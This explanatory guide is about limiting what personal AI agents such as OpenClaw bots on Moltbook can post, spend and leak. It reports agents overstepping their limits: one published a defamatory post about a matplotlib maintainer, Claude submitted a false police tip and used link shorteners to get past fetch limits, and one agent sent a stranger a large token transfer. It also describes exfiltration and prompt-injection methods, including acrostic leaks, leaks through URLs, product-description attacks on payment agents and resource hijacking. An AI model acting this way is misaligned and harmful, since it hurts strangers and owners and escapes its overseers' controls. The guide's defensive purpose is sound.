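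If the agent has to ask the user for approval and she is awake to answer, a prompt that only mentions a reply to a thread about agent setups gives her no reason to refuse. She would have a reason if the prompt included the warning "this comment contains text from your notes about a client." To produce that warning, the software has to track where the text came from, even when it came from long-term memory already in the conversation. Leaks from that memory are also harder for automated review to catch, because no suspicious file access comes before them.

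An automated reviewer would probably block a reply that contained a whole configuration file with passwords, but it would be less likely to block a friendly paragraph that mentioned the unannounced product. Denying the forum agent access to the notes is much better protection than a human or automated gate, because no reviewer then has to recognize a leak.

Gates are more useful in the fourth case, where the agent deletes Ruth's receipts while clearing out old newsletters. She has just made the request, so she is probably at her desk, but whether she catches the mistake depends on the prompt's wording. "Delete 340 messages from these senders?" sounds like what she asked for. Asking about each message separately would produce 340 prompts, and she would stop reading long before the first receipt. A single prompt that gives the number of deletions from each folder, 312 from the inbox and 28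 from receipts, gives her a good chance of noticing the mistake.

An automated reviewer might well miss it. Ruth did ask the agent to delete mail from these senders, and the reviewers' typical error is to accept a related request as permission for a more destructive action. The reviewer also has no information about what the receipts are for.

Ruth can make both kinds of error less harmful by allowing the agent to move messages to the trash but not to empty it. Yan suggests a similar approach for reversible actions, in which the agent proceeds after a short countdown and the user can cancel the action before then or undo it afterward. Ruth would then only have to notice that her receipts were missing before the mail service permanently deleted them, rather than predict every mistake at the prompt.

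## Permission to post

Ruth can't take back a comment once people and other agents have read it, whereas she can restore a receipt from the trash. Deleting the comment may not remove every copy, since one research team alone has collected 1.3 million Moltbook posts. She should therefore treat permission to post as separate from permission to read, and ask whether her agent needs to post at all.

Moltbook's API key covers both reading and posting, so Ruth has to separate them herself, with a credential broker or a small tool that fetches threads but can't send anything. An agent that only reads can still tell her about a useful skill or a clever way to control a phone. It can't ask the author a question, which is a loss if she wanted it to take part in discussions.

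An agent that can post may cause three kinds of harm:

- It may disclose information about Ruth or someone else. This risk depends on what is in its context.
- It may act under her name, for example by promising a client's competitor some work or, as with the MoltMatch profile, by describing her to strangers. This risk depends on which accounts it uses.
- It may harm or mislead strangers by attacking someone or inventing facts. For this it needs neither private data nor Ruth's name.

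Most of the protections in the earlier sections address the first two, so an owner can follow all of them and still run an agent that hurts other people.

### How a post completes a leak

To steal data through an agent on most of the web, an attacker has to persuade the agent to contact a server the attacker controls, and a network filter can block that connection. On a forum, the attacker only has to get the agent to post the data in a comment, then read the public thread. The filter allows the comment because the agent is supposed to post there, and the thread doesn't show who copied the data.

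An agent can leak a secret without writing it out. An attacker could post a request for a reply in which the first letters of the sentences spell out a password, and a filter that searches for the password itself would miss it. Private messages are no safer, as the keys found in Moltbook's open database showed.

An agent can also leak data by reading, because a web address can contain text that the site's operator sees when the agent requests the page. Ruth's reading tool should therefore accept only a Moltbook post number, not a web address.

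### Leaks without an attacker

An agent may also disclose private information while doing an ordinary task. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens. Wang and Zhang ran six open-source services on an isolated network: a knowledge base, two chat programs, email, a calendar and a social network. They filled these with invented records, including diagnoses, salaries and tax details, and gave agents 389 tasks. A single document could contain both information the agent needed and information it should keep private, so the agent had to decide what to leave out.

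Three other models judged each agent's final message or post. A task counted as a leak if at least two of them found a protected fact in it.

| Model | No safeguard | Told to protect privacy | Outgoing text audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 27.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini-Flash-2.5 | 40.3% | 37.6% | 18.1% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 46.5% | 44.5% | 16.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 54.8% | 52.1% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.8% | 53.9% | 19.3% |
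| Average | 46.8% | 43.0% | 17.8% |

Telling the agents to be careful made little difference. In the audit in the last column, a model first lists the facts the agent has read, along with whom each fact concerns and who should receive it. Before any text goes out, the model decides whether to let each fact pass, replace it with something vaguer or block it. It let 38% pass, made 52% vaguer and blocked 10%.

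When the auditor checked only whether a fact identified someone other than the owner, 26.5% of tasks still leaked. The rate was 17.8% when it checked more broadly whether it was appropriate to share the fact with that recipient for that purpose. The difference matters to Ruth because her client's unannounced product doesn't identify a person, so a filter for personal details could miss it.

The choice of auditor mattered more than the choice of agent. In a separate test, two agents' leak rates differed by 22.7 percentage points without a safeguard but by 1.6 points when the same auditor checked both. An owner who runs a cheap model on the forum might therefore gain a lot by having a better model check only its outgoing messages.

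The audit barely changed the average helpfulness score, which went from 2.60 to 2.59 out of 3. In at least one task, though, it made a message so vague that it no longer answered anything. It also failed to list about 30% of the protected facts the agents had read, so it couldn't block them.

These percentages can't be used to predict how often an agent will leak something on Moltbook, because they cover all outgoing text, most of the services were private, and nobody has checked the judges' verdicts against a person's. A public forum is also simpler in that the audience is everyone and no private fact belongs there, but it has attackers. Wang and Zhang warn against relying on the audit for security, since the audit lets text through when it fails and an attacker may be able to make it fail.

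### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that closing the proposal was routine. The project requires a person who understands each change, and its maintainers had reserved this task for beginners.

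The agent replied with a link to a post on its own blog (Willison, 2026). In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened by AI. It had searched the web for personal information about him, and it mixed his real record of contributions with invented details. The agent later apologized but left the post up. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

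The agent's owner later came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published. By the standards of the earlier sections, this owner had been careful. The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine and had its own accounts, to keep the owner's personal data from leaking. These precautions seem to have protected the owner, but they did nothing for Shambaugh because the agent needed only public information and permission to publish.

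The owner had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, so the owner could read the blog instead of getting messages. A private log would have served that purpose without giving the agent an audience. When the agent reported comments on its code, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner says nobody reviewed the attack before the agent published it.

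The agent's personality file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It also had rules against being an asshole and leaking private information. The agent clearly broke the first rule but may have kept the second. The agent could edit the file, so it isn't certain who wrote the more combative lines. The owner said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up some of this there.

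The owner's account of events is unverified, so the owner may have ordered the attack. Shambaugh analyzed activity records that show the agent working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the post eight hours in. That suggests software was doing the work, but doesn't rule out an instruction from a person. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. If the owner did order it, no control that owners choose for themselves would have helped.

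404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar case, in which an agent wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. In both cases, volunteers rejected an agent's work, and the agent could publish elsewhere.

### The false tip to the police

In the second case, Anthropic was running its own model in a test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the relevant part of the report.

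Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. It filled in the form as a witness, writing that it remembered "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or make destructive submissions, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". "Destructive" is a poor test for public writing because a false witness statement deletes nothing and looks much like a true one, but does harm when somebody believes it.

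Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic says all the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, though in this case that was largely because of the website's spam filter.

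Anthropic says most of the behaviors in its report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because no obstacle appears in the published account and the model finished a task it had made up. So the instruction to stop at obstacles might have made no difference.

The case matters to owners because a scheduled forum visit also gives an agent a vague job on pages that strangers wrote. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might have recognized that an example didn't belong in the form. But an owner has good reason to choose a cheap model for a check that runs 48 times a day.

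### What each control would have changed

| Control | The attack on Shambaugh | The false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pseudonymous account | The owner already used one | No change, since the form required no account |
| No private data in context | The owner says this was already so | No change, since the model invented the tip |
| Drafts held for review | Would have stopped it if the owner had read and rejected the draft | Would have stopped it if a tester had read and rejected the draft |
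| Outbound privacy filter | Probably no change, since the post used public and invented details | Probably no change |
| Rate limit | Could have delayed a second attack post, but not the first | No change, since one submission was enough |
| List of sites where the agent may write | Only if the list also restricted what it could do on GitHub | Would have stopped it |

The first two controls protect owners. AgentPrivArena adds a reason to keep private data out of the posting agent's reach. In its tests, 79.2% of the protected facts entered the agents' context during ordinary work, and the audit reduced this only to 74.2%. An agent with access to Ruth's files will probably read the sensitive parts.

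A pseudonymous account keeps an agent's bad comment from appearing under Ruth's name. Moltbook's claim procedure publicly ties the agent to an X account, so she would need a separate X account for the agent. The pseudonym would also stop protecting her if the agent knew her name and mentioned it.

**Lists of permitted sites** work best when they treat reading and writing separately. Anthropic's test required the model to read random pages, but the model could have submitted its forms to copies of those pages on a private server. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since taken the broader step of cutting live web access for internal evaluations.

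The matplotlib case shows why a permission that names only a site is too broad. MJ Rathbun published its code, comments and blog through GitHub's command-line tool, so a list that allowed GitHub would have allowed the attack. A tool that could only propose code and reply to comments would have kept the agent from running a blog. The agent could still have insulted Shambaugh in a reply, but the project's maintainers could have hidden the reply.

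There is some evidence that such lists work. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw stopped an agent from fetching arbitrary web pages. But the software has to check where a link finally leads. In another of the four behaviors in Anthropic's report, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool.

**Holding drafts** is the only control in the table that could have stopped both incidents without anyone predicting them. It works only if someone reads the drafts carefully, and Yan's participants approved many actions they hadn't asked for, including public posts. MJ Rathbun's owner had already told the agent to stop asking. A draft queue should therefore delete, not publish, any draft the owner hasn't approved within a day or so, so that the agent stops posting if its owner loses interest.

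Drafts are easier to judge than commands in one way, because Ruth can tell from reading a comment whether she would be ashamed of it. But she may not notice a false claim about a stranger, so for any post that criticizes a named person, the queue could show her the thread the agent is answering.

**Rate limits** are weak by themselves, since one post was enough in both cases. They help mainly by making review practical. If the agent writes a comment on every half-hourly visit, Ruth gets 48 drafts a day and is unlikely to read them all carefully, but she might if the limit were three. A limit also slows an attacker who is trying to extract a long file one comment at a time.

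**Outbound filters** have the best supporting measurements, but these cover only disclosure. AgentPrivArena didn't test whether an auditor can recognize defamation or an invented witness. A model might do this fairly well when the text attacks someone by name. The false tip would be harder to recognize, because the auditor would have to notice that the agent had seen nothing and that the page described nobody.

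A filter would help more in Ruth's first situation, where a post contains a request for her agent's notes. Wang and Zhang's auditor sees what the agent has read, so it could recognize the client's name in a draft comment. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have more trouble because it doesn't receive tool results. But Ruth's auditor would also read the hostile post, which might mislead it as well as the agent. A leak rate of 17.8% on ordinary tasks is also far too high for a filter to be her main protection.

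### Who answers for a post

A forum's terms can make owners responsible for what their agents write, but a stranger can't hold an owner responsible without knowing who the owner is. The police in Philadelphia knew whom to blame once Anthropic had told them. Shambaugh didn't know, and for days he could only ask the owner to get in touch while the agent went on submitting code to other projects. The owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack and never gave a name.

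In its first weeks, Moltbook's claim procedure did little to establish who owned an agent. According to Shambaugh, an owner needed only an unverified X account to join. He wants rules that identify AI agents, make their operators liable and let people trace their owners. Platforms would have to enforce these rules.

That conflicts only partly with the advice to use a pseudonymous account. Ruth can keep her name off the agent's profile and still list a contact address there, so that anyone the agent has wronged can ask her to remove a post or switch the agent off. She should check that address herself rather than have the agent read it, so that complaints about the agent reach her.

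The forum may also know who Ruth is, which creates a risk in her second situation. When Moltbook's database was open, it exposed owners' email addresses, so a pseudonym that the site can trace stays private only if the site is secure. Anyone with the agent's leaked key could also publish under its name, and none of the controls on her laptop would apply to those posts. She would have to revoke the key and explain that the posts weren't her agent's. A private log of everything the agent sent, kept where the agent can't change it, would give her some evidence for that.

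## Spending authority

Ruth's agent can spend her money because she gave it a wallet holding $200. If she pays her model provider by usage, the agent also costs her money whenever it runs, including during its half-hourly visits to Moltbook. A stranger with the leaked forum key can embarrass her but can't spend her money.

Payment methods differ in how much a misled agent could spend before something outside the agent stops it:

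| Payment method | What a misled agent can spend | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved card | Up to the card's limit, at any shop that accepts it | The issuer's fraud checks, or a separate card with a low limit |
| Bank or exchange login | Everything in the account, and possibly borrowed money | A confirmation request on the owner's phone |
| Crypto wallet key | Everything in the wallet, including later deposits | Nothing, once the network has accepted the transfer |
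| Prepaid balance | Whatever the owner has loaded | The balance running out |
| Metered service, such as model usage | Whatever the provider will bill | A spending limit at the provider |

A login is a particularly bad choice because the agent may be able to raise the account's limits. If the bank sends confirmation codes by email, an agent that reads Ruth's mail can confirm its own payments. Metered services are the easiest to overlook. They charge by use, so an approval gate for purchases doesn't cover them.

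### The most an owner can lose

An owner can limit the balance, the size of each payment, the total per day, the permitted payees and how long the permission lasts. The balance and the daily cap together give a simple bound:

loss ≤ the smaller of *B* and *c* × *d*

Here *B* is the balance, *c* is the daily cap and *d* is the number of days until the owner notices. Suppose Ruth moves $50 into a prepaid wallet for the agent, keeps the other $150 out of its reach, and sets a cap of $20 a day. If something goes wrong and she notices after three days, the cap alone would allow $60, but the wallet holds only $50, so that is the most she can lose. If she notices after one day, she loses at most $20. A payment alert on her phone can therefore protect her as much as a lower cap, provided the wallet service sends it rather than the agent.

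The other limits affect the bound less directly. A cap on each payment doesn't lower the bound, since the agent can pay many times, but it does prevent a single large mistake. An expiry date limits *d* even if Ruth never checks. A list of payees mostly determines who gets the money, and a shop she knows is more likely than a stranger to return it.

Some ordinary settings make the real bound higher than it looks. If the wallet refills itself from Ruth's card, *B* is no longer $50, and only the daily cap limits her loss. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend $20 just before and $20 just after, so *d* has to count calendar dates. Caps can also apply to each payee separately. The payments company Dakota warns in its documentation that each new payee then adds a new budget, and it requires owners to set a total ceiling before adding a payee. With three payees and no ceiling, Ruth's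 agent could spend $60 a day instead of $20.

The bound also covers only one payment method. If the agent has a wallet, a saved card and a model account, Ruth has to add up the three bounds.

### A full wallet key

None of this works if the agent holds the wallet's private key, the secret that signs transfers. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature, so a daily cap in the agent's settings restricts only software that checks those settings. Ruth could lose all $200 in one transfer, and anything she paid in later could be taken too. If someone stole the key, she couldn't change it as she would a password, and would have to move the money to a new wallet before the thief took it.

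The best-documented large transfer by a personal agent involved this kind of access. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, wrote on 20 February 2026 that he had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a crypto wallet. He wanted it to turn $50,000 into $1 million. Within three days, a stranger on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, to pay for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent sent him about 52.4 million LOBSTAR, its own memecoin.

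Estimates of the tokens' value range from roughly $250,000, in Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026), to about $442,000. The price was moving quickly, and selling about 5% of all existing tokens would have pushed it down. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports blockchain data showing that the recipient sold part of the tokens for about $40,000.

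The cause is less certain. ForkLog reports an X user's suggestion that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number and sent a thousand times as many. The figures fit this explanation, though SolanaFloor links the mistake to a session reset. Either way, the agent chose to give the stranger money after he told it a sad story, and he used no technical trick.

A cap enforced outside the agent would have stopped the transfer, because it would have applied to the amount actually sent rather than the amount the agent intended to send. Pash was running a public experiment with a volatile token, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary owners lose money. But Ruth's agent could make the same mistake with any wallet it fully controls.

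### Paying for web services with x402

Agents can also pay for individual web requests through x402, a payment standard that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, contributed to a new foundation. The foundation started work in July 2026 with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The x402 specification describes the process:

1. The agent requests something from a paid service, such as a market-data site.
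2. The service replies that it requires payment, and states the amount, currency, recipient and time limit.
3. The agent's payment software signs an authorization for that amount and recipient. It includes a start time, an end time and a number that works only once.
4. The software repeats the request with the authorization attached.
5. The service, often through a company called a facilitator, checks the authorization, collects the money on a blockchain and delivers the data.

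The authorization in the specification's example is for one cent (10,000 of the smallest units of the digital dollar USDC) and is valid for 65 seconds. Someone who copies it can't redirect the money or collect it twice, so it is much safer to send than a card number.

The facilitator checks whether the payment is valid, but not whether Ruth wanted it. The specification leaves budgets to the payer's software. At one cent each, 5,000 requests would empty Ruth's $50 wallet without any single payment being large enough to attract attention, so she needs a cap on total spending.

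Where that cap is enforced matters. Fireblocks, which sells wallet services to companies, says that its x402 agent has no spending limit of its own and never holds the private key. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks applies the customer's rules first. MetaMask, a crypto wallet, offers individuals a similar separation. In its *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)*, the agent shows the owner the amount and recipient and waits for her approval, and the wallet does the signing.

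Coinbase puts spending limits in the payer's software, which sets money aside before each payment and releases it if the payment fails. Without that step, an agent with $5 left for the day could send two $4 payments at the same moment and have both pass the check. If the outcome is unclear, the money stays reserved, so errors lead to underspending rather than overspending. However, a hostile skill that could read the signing key could pay without using this software.

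Base, a blockchain network that supports x402, advises developers to track an agent's total spending across separate programs. Otherwise the agent might get a new allowance every time it restarted. Base also advises keeping the wallet's rules independent of any instructions a service sends back, since a paid service is another source of text from strangers.

Units are another possible source of error. The software company Brickken has owners write their x402 ceiling in the currency's smallest unit, because a service's price quote doesn't always include the currency's number of decimal places. This avoids ambiguity for the software but makes it easier for owners to type too many zeros.

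An agent may pay the right amount and still get nothing. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) demonstrates practical attacks in which either the service is delivered without payment or the customer pays and gets nothing. At a cent per request, this hardly matters to Ruth, but it is a reason to keep each payment small.

### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant for shopping. It lets an owner sign her agent's limits so that the companies handling a payment can check them. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats prompt injection as impossible to prevent and every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on limits to contain the damage.

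If the owner is present, she approves the final purchase herself. If she will be away, she signs an "open" mandate that contains her limits, and the agent later produces a "closed" one for a particular purchase, much as a program attenuates a capability token. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for the second case:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. Both include the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
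2. A trusted screen, which no language model may control, shows them to the owner, and she approves them.
3. The agent finds something to buy. The merchant signs a checkout that states the items and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates that contain a fingerprint of that checkout, so they can't pay for a different one.
5. The merchant checks the purchase against the owner's limits. The credential provider, which holds her payment details, checks the payment and releases a credential for it.
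6. The merchant and the payment companies return signed receipts.

Ordinary code has to make these checks, even if a company uses a language model for other work. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, Ruth could express her limits like this:

| What Ruth wants | AP2 limit | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| No payment over $20 | Amount range | Maximum of 2,000 cents |
| One payment a day | Agent recurrence | Daily |
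| No more than $50 in total | Budget | $50 |
| Only shops she knows | Allowed payees | A list of shops |
| Permission ends on Friday | Expiry | Friday's date |

This is slightly stricter than a cap of $20 a day, because the agent can't split the $20 between two purchases. The page defines the amount range in whole cents, but a short example gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote 2,000 to mean cents and another's read it as dollars, Ruth's $20 limit would become $2,000.

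Enforcing the total budget requires someone to add up earlier payments. A misled agent could try to use one open mandate for several purchases before the first is complete. AP2 forbids this but lets payment companies choose whether to reject overlapping mandates. Requiring them to reject such mandates would be safer, since AP2 already treats the agent as a possible attacker.

### Valid signatures on a bad purchase

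The signatures prove what the agent bought and that nobody changed it afterwards, but they don't show why the agent chose it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) made this point about an early version of AP2, with a test of only ten trials on one shopping task. Two larger studies have since examined the current version.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) added misleading text to product descriptions and tested the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. One attack made the agent look up another customer's payment details in 90% of attempts. A second made the agent, in 56% of attempts, assemble a purchase that didn't match what the user had seen. A third used a factual claim about stock or about which product had succeeded another, with no instruction, and moved the agent from the cheaper item to a more expensive one 73.3% of the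 time.

The third attack worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested. It worked only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies, so training can apparently reduce the problem a great deal. They also built a defense that checks each purchase against the listing the user saw. It blocked the first two attacks without blocking legitimate purchases, but it can't block the third because nothing in the purchase is inconsistent. Instead, it asks the user to confirm spending she hadn't authorized. If she has stated a budget in advance, the defense doesn't need to interrupt legitimate purchases.

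The third attack is irritating for Ruth, but with a $20 maximum, the worst result is a $20 purchase when a cheaper one would have done. Signing the wrong maximum is a larger danger for her.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, show how this could happen. A user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. An update has loosened the instructions of a sub-agent that compares proposed limits with the user's request. A dishonest merchant states in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its quote tool supplies a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees both terms described as normal for checkout and signs. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

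This attack needs several things to go wrong together. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated it on a test system they built because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. They list 48 threats and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. For the camera case, they propose that the approval screen should reject any maximum above the limit the user originally stated, and any missing payee restriction she hasn't explicitly accepted. This remedy doesn't depend on her reading carefully.

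Without a public deployment, AP2 also offers Ruth little protection today. For now, a small prepaid balance gives her a comparable spending limit without requiring merchants to adopt a new protocol.

### Card tokens and refunds

A card network can replace a card number with a token, a substitute number that works only under certain conditions. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* anticipates that networks will issue tokens specifically for agents' purchases. Under AP2, the merchant's payment processor must check that the credential it receives is for that checkout, so a thief who took it from the merchant couldn't use it elsewhere.

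AP2 doesn't specify what other restrictions a network puts on its tokens, so Ruth would have to ask her card issuer whether she can set a maximum amount or a list of shops. These restrictions limit the agent's spending but don't improve its choice of product. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system records what the customer authorized. Louck and colleagues describe it as evidence for disputes, not a way to prevent a bad payment.

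It is unclear whether refund rules cover a payment by a misled agent. Refund claims for card and bank payments often depend on whether the customer authorized the payment. Ruth clearly hasn't authorized a payment by a thief who copied her card number, but if she gives the card to her agent and a forum post persuades it to pay the wrong person, the recipient can argue that she authorized that payment. AP2's documentation lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer among those who might be accountable, and its specification leaves dispute resolution to others.

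In a dispute, a signed mandate could help Ruth if the agent paid $80 under a $50 limit, because somebody failed to check the limit, or help the merchant if the agent paid $50 for something useless. Payments through x402 are worse for Ruth because, according to Brickken, they are non-refundable. A seller can still choose to return the money, but Ruth should count any payment to a stranger as lost when she decides how much to load.

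### Work for a stranger at the owner's expense

An attacker can also benefit from Ruth's money without receiving a payment, by getting her agent to do work she pays for. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this resource hijacking in *Beyond Direct Access*. They wrote 300 scenarios, each with three versions of an attacker's request. The requests targeted six kinds of resource, including computing power, usage budgets, private documents and the owner's reputation. The agents ran in isolated simulations that recorded their actions, so an agent that only claimed to have done the work didn't count as hijacked.

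The researchers also had the attacker ask for the same resources directly, for example by requesting an API key instead of asking the agent to use it:

| Model in OpenClaw | Handed over the resource | Used it for the attacker | Used budgets and quotas for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% | 82.3% |
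| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% | 79.3% |

The models had evidently learned to protect a key but not the paid resources it gives access to. Of the attacks that failed against Gemini, only 4.8% failed because it refused or raised a concern, while in 83.3% it never used the resource, so its lower rate of successful attacks doesn't show greater caution.

These rates are probably too high for an ordinary forum visit, because the attacker's text in the test arrived as a request to the agent, whereas OpenClaw labels a forum post as outside material. But Zeng and colleagues also tried the attack on Moltbook, against an agent they had deployed themselves. When they asked it to evaluate a model on some samples, it ran the evaluation through its own paid API and returned the results without revealing the API key.

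Such a request gets past most of the protections in the earlier sections. A credential broker hides the key, but the attacker doesn't need to see it. A network filter allows the traffic because the agent contacts only Moltbook and its model provider. A separate forum agent with no files, wallet or command line still has model usage that an attacker would want.

Zeng and colleagues tested four defenses. Adding a safety policy to the agent's instructions lowered the average attack success rate from 84.1% to 57.1%, but also lowered legitimate task completion from 90.4% to 64.6%. With their own defense, ResGate, 23.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 89.3% of legitimate tasks. ResGate uses a model to work out which resources a request would use, then ordinary code to check whether the requester may use them. The requester's identity comes from the login system, so an attacker can't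 gain access by claiming to be the owner.

ResGate fits a chat group better than a forum visit because it checks only the request that starts a task. On a scheduled visit, that request comes from Ruth's own gateway, so ResGate does not check the stranger's request, which appears later in a thread.

A hard limit at the model provider is simpler. Suppose the agent visits the forum every half hour and each visit normally costs 10 cents, for a total of $4.80 a day. If Ruth gives the agent its own model account with a limit of $6 a day, a 30-day bill can't exceed $180, even if she doesn't look at it until the end of the month. The gateway could also end each visit after a fixed number of model calls, which would stop one long job from using up the day's allowance. An email warning at $6 wouldn't cap the bill, because the agent could keep spending until Ruth read it.

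### A leaked database and a hostile skill

In Ruth's second test case, the forum's database leaks, perhaps exposing a model provider's key in a private message, as happened at Moltbook. A spending limit set at the provider would apply to anyone who has the key, while a limit in the agent's own software wouldn't restrict an outsider who doesn't use that software. If the forum agent has its own key, Ruth can also cancel that key without stopping the agent that handles her mail.

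The third case, a skill with hostile code, shows why the wallet needs the same separation. If Ruth's wallet key is in a file that the skill's script can read, the script can take all $200 at once. If a separate service holds the key, the script can still get payments, but only within her limits. With $50 in the wallet and a $20 daily cap, the script gets $20 on the first day, and a payment alert gives Ruth a chance to stop it before it takes more the next day. If she limits payments to a list of permitted payees, the script gets nothing unless the attacker can collect money through one of them, which is a real possibility if the list includes a large marketplace where anyone can sell.

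Like a credential broker, the service has to run outside Ruth's own user account, or the script could simply raise the cap.

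## How owners set permissions in practice

OpenClaw gives agents broad permissions by default. If Ruth installs it on her laptop and changes nothing, her agent runs commands under her user account without asking her. *Security*, OpenClaw's guide to safe configuration, calls this "intentional UX" (user experience) and "not a vulnerability by itself".

### OpenClaw's defaults and its hardened settings

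The same guide offers a much stricter configuration, the "hardened baseline", that an owner can copy into her settings.

| What the setting controls | Default | Hardened baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Commands on the owner's machine | Run without a prompt | Refused |
| File tools | Can open files outside the workspace | Denied |
| Connections to the gateway | Only from the same machine | The same, with a long random token |
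| Chats with several people | One shared conversation, unless the setup program separates them | A separate conversation for each person |
| Messages from strangers | Ignored until the owner approves the sender | The same |

OpenClaw's default settings are fairly strict about who may talk to the agent but loose about what it may do. They suit an agent that hears only from its owner, but they are a poor fit for one on Moltbook, which reads strangers' posts even if those strangers can't message it. According to OpenClaw's guide, web pages, emails and documents can carry hostile instructions even when only the owner can write to the agent.

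Under the baseline, Ruth's agent could still chat with her, but it couldn't run tests or fix bugs. It probably couldn't visit Moltbook either, unless she gave it a dedicated tool for sending web requests to the site. The guide tells owners to turn tools back on selectively, for agents they trust. An earlier version, from May, advised starting with "the smallest access that still works" and widening it as confidence grows. An owner who keeps the defaults instead gives her agent full command access on its first day.

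OpenClaw also includes an audit command that checks an owner's settings and warns about unrestricted commands. Its automatic repair is deliberately narrow. It restricts open chat groups, hides sensitive details in logs and tightens file permissions, but does not change the command or sandbox settings. After the repair, an agent can still execute any command without asking if those settings already allowed it.

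Version 2.0, from 30 August, took a similar approach. The Register's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that this version added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, and that its new credential store doesn't encrypt credentials on disk. Installation is quicker partly because it postpones the complicated settings. That makes the defaults matter more, since a new owner can start chatting with her agent before she has seen the alternatives.

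Defaults can also change quickly. OpenClaw shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before its long pause to prepare version 2.0 (Rudolph, 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*). So Ruth should run the audit after each update, even if she checked her settings a month ago.

### Whether a misled agent counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers usually close a security report without action if it shows only that planted text misled an agent. To count as a vulnerability, the attack also has to get past a boundary the software is supposed to enforce, such as a login check, a tool policy or the sandbox.

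OpenClaw's maintainers intend each gateway to serve one trusted person who wants an assistant that can act on her computer. They leave it to the owner to limit what a manipulated agent could do. If she has allowed every command and someone uses a post to manipulate the agent into running one, OpenClaw has enforced the permissions she gave it, so there is no bug in the code to fix.

This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it fits poorly with the defaults. By default, the sandbox is off and commands are unrestricted, so an attacker has no boundary to get past, and a post that made Ruth's agent upload her SSH keys might not qualify as a vulnerability. Ruth also never decided to allow every command, since that was the default and she didn't change it.

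Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASTELD*, a comparison of agent platforms, that OpenClaw's most serious vulnerabilities came from the same choices that opened it to non-technical people. They point to its chat interface, its system-level access and a skill marketplace where anyone could publish. The security company Sophos says in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that people can run OpenClaw safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data, and that even organizations with deep security experience would struggle to configure it well. Running it that way would rule out nearly everything Ruth uses her agent for.

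Jamieson O'Reilly, one of the researchers who found Moltbook's open database, holds a view closer to the maintainers'. In 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, he accepts that there will always be a trade-off between capability and risk. He wants better permission models and sandboxes to contain any compromise, and he tells owners not to give an agent access to everything "just because it's convenient".

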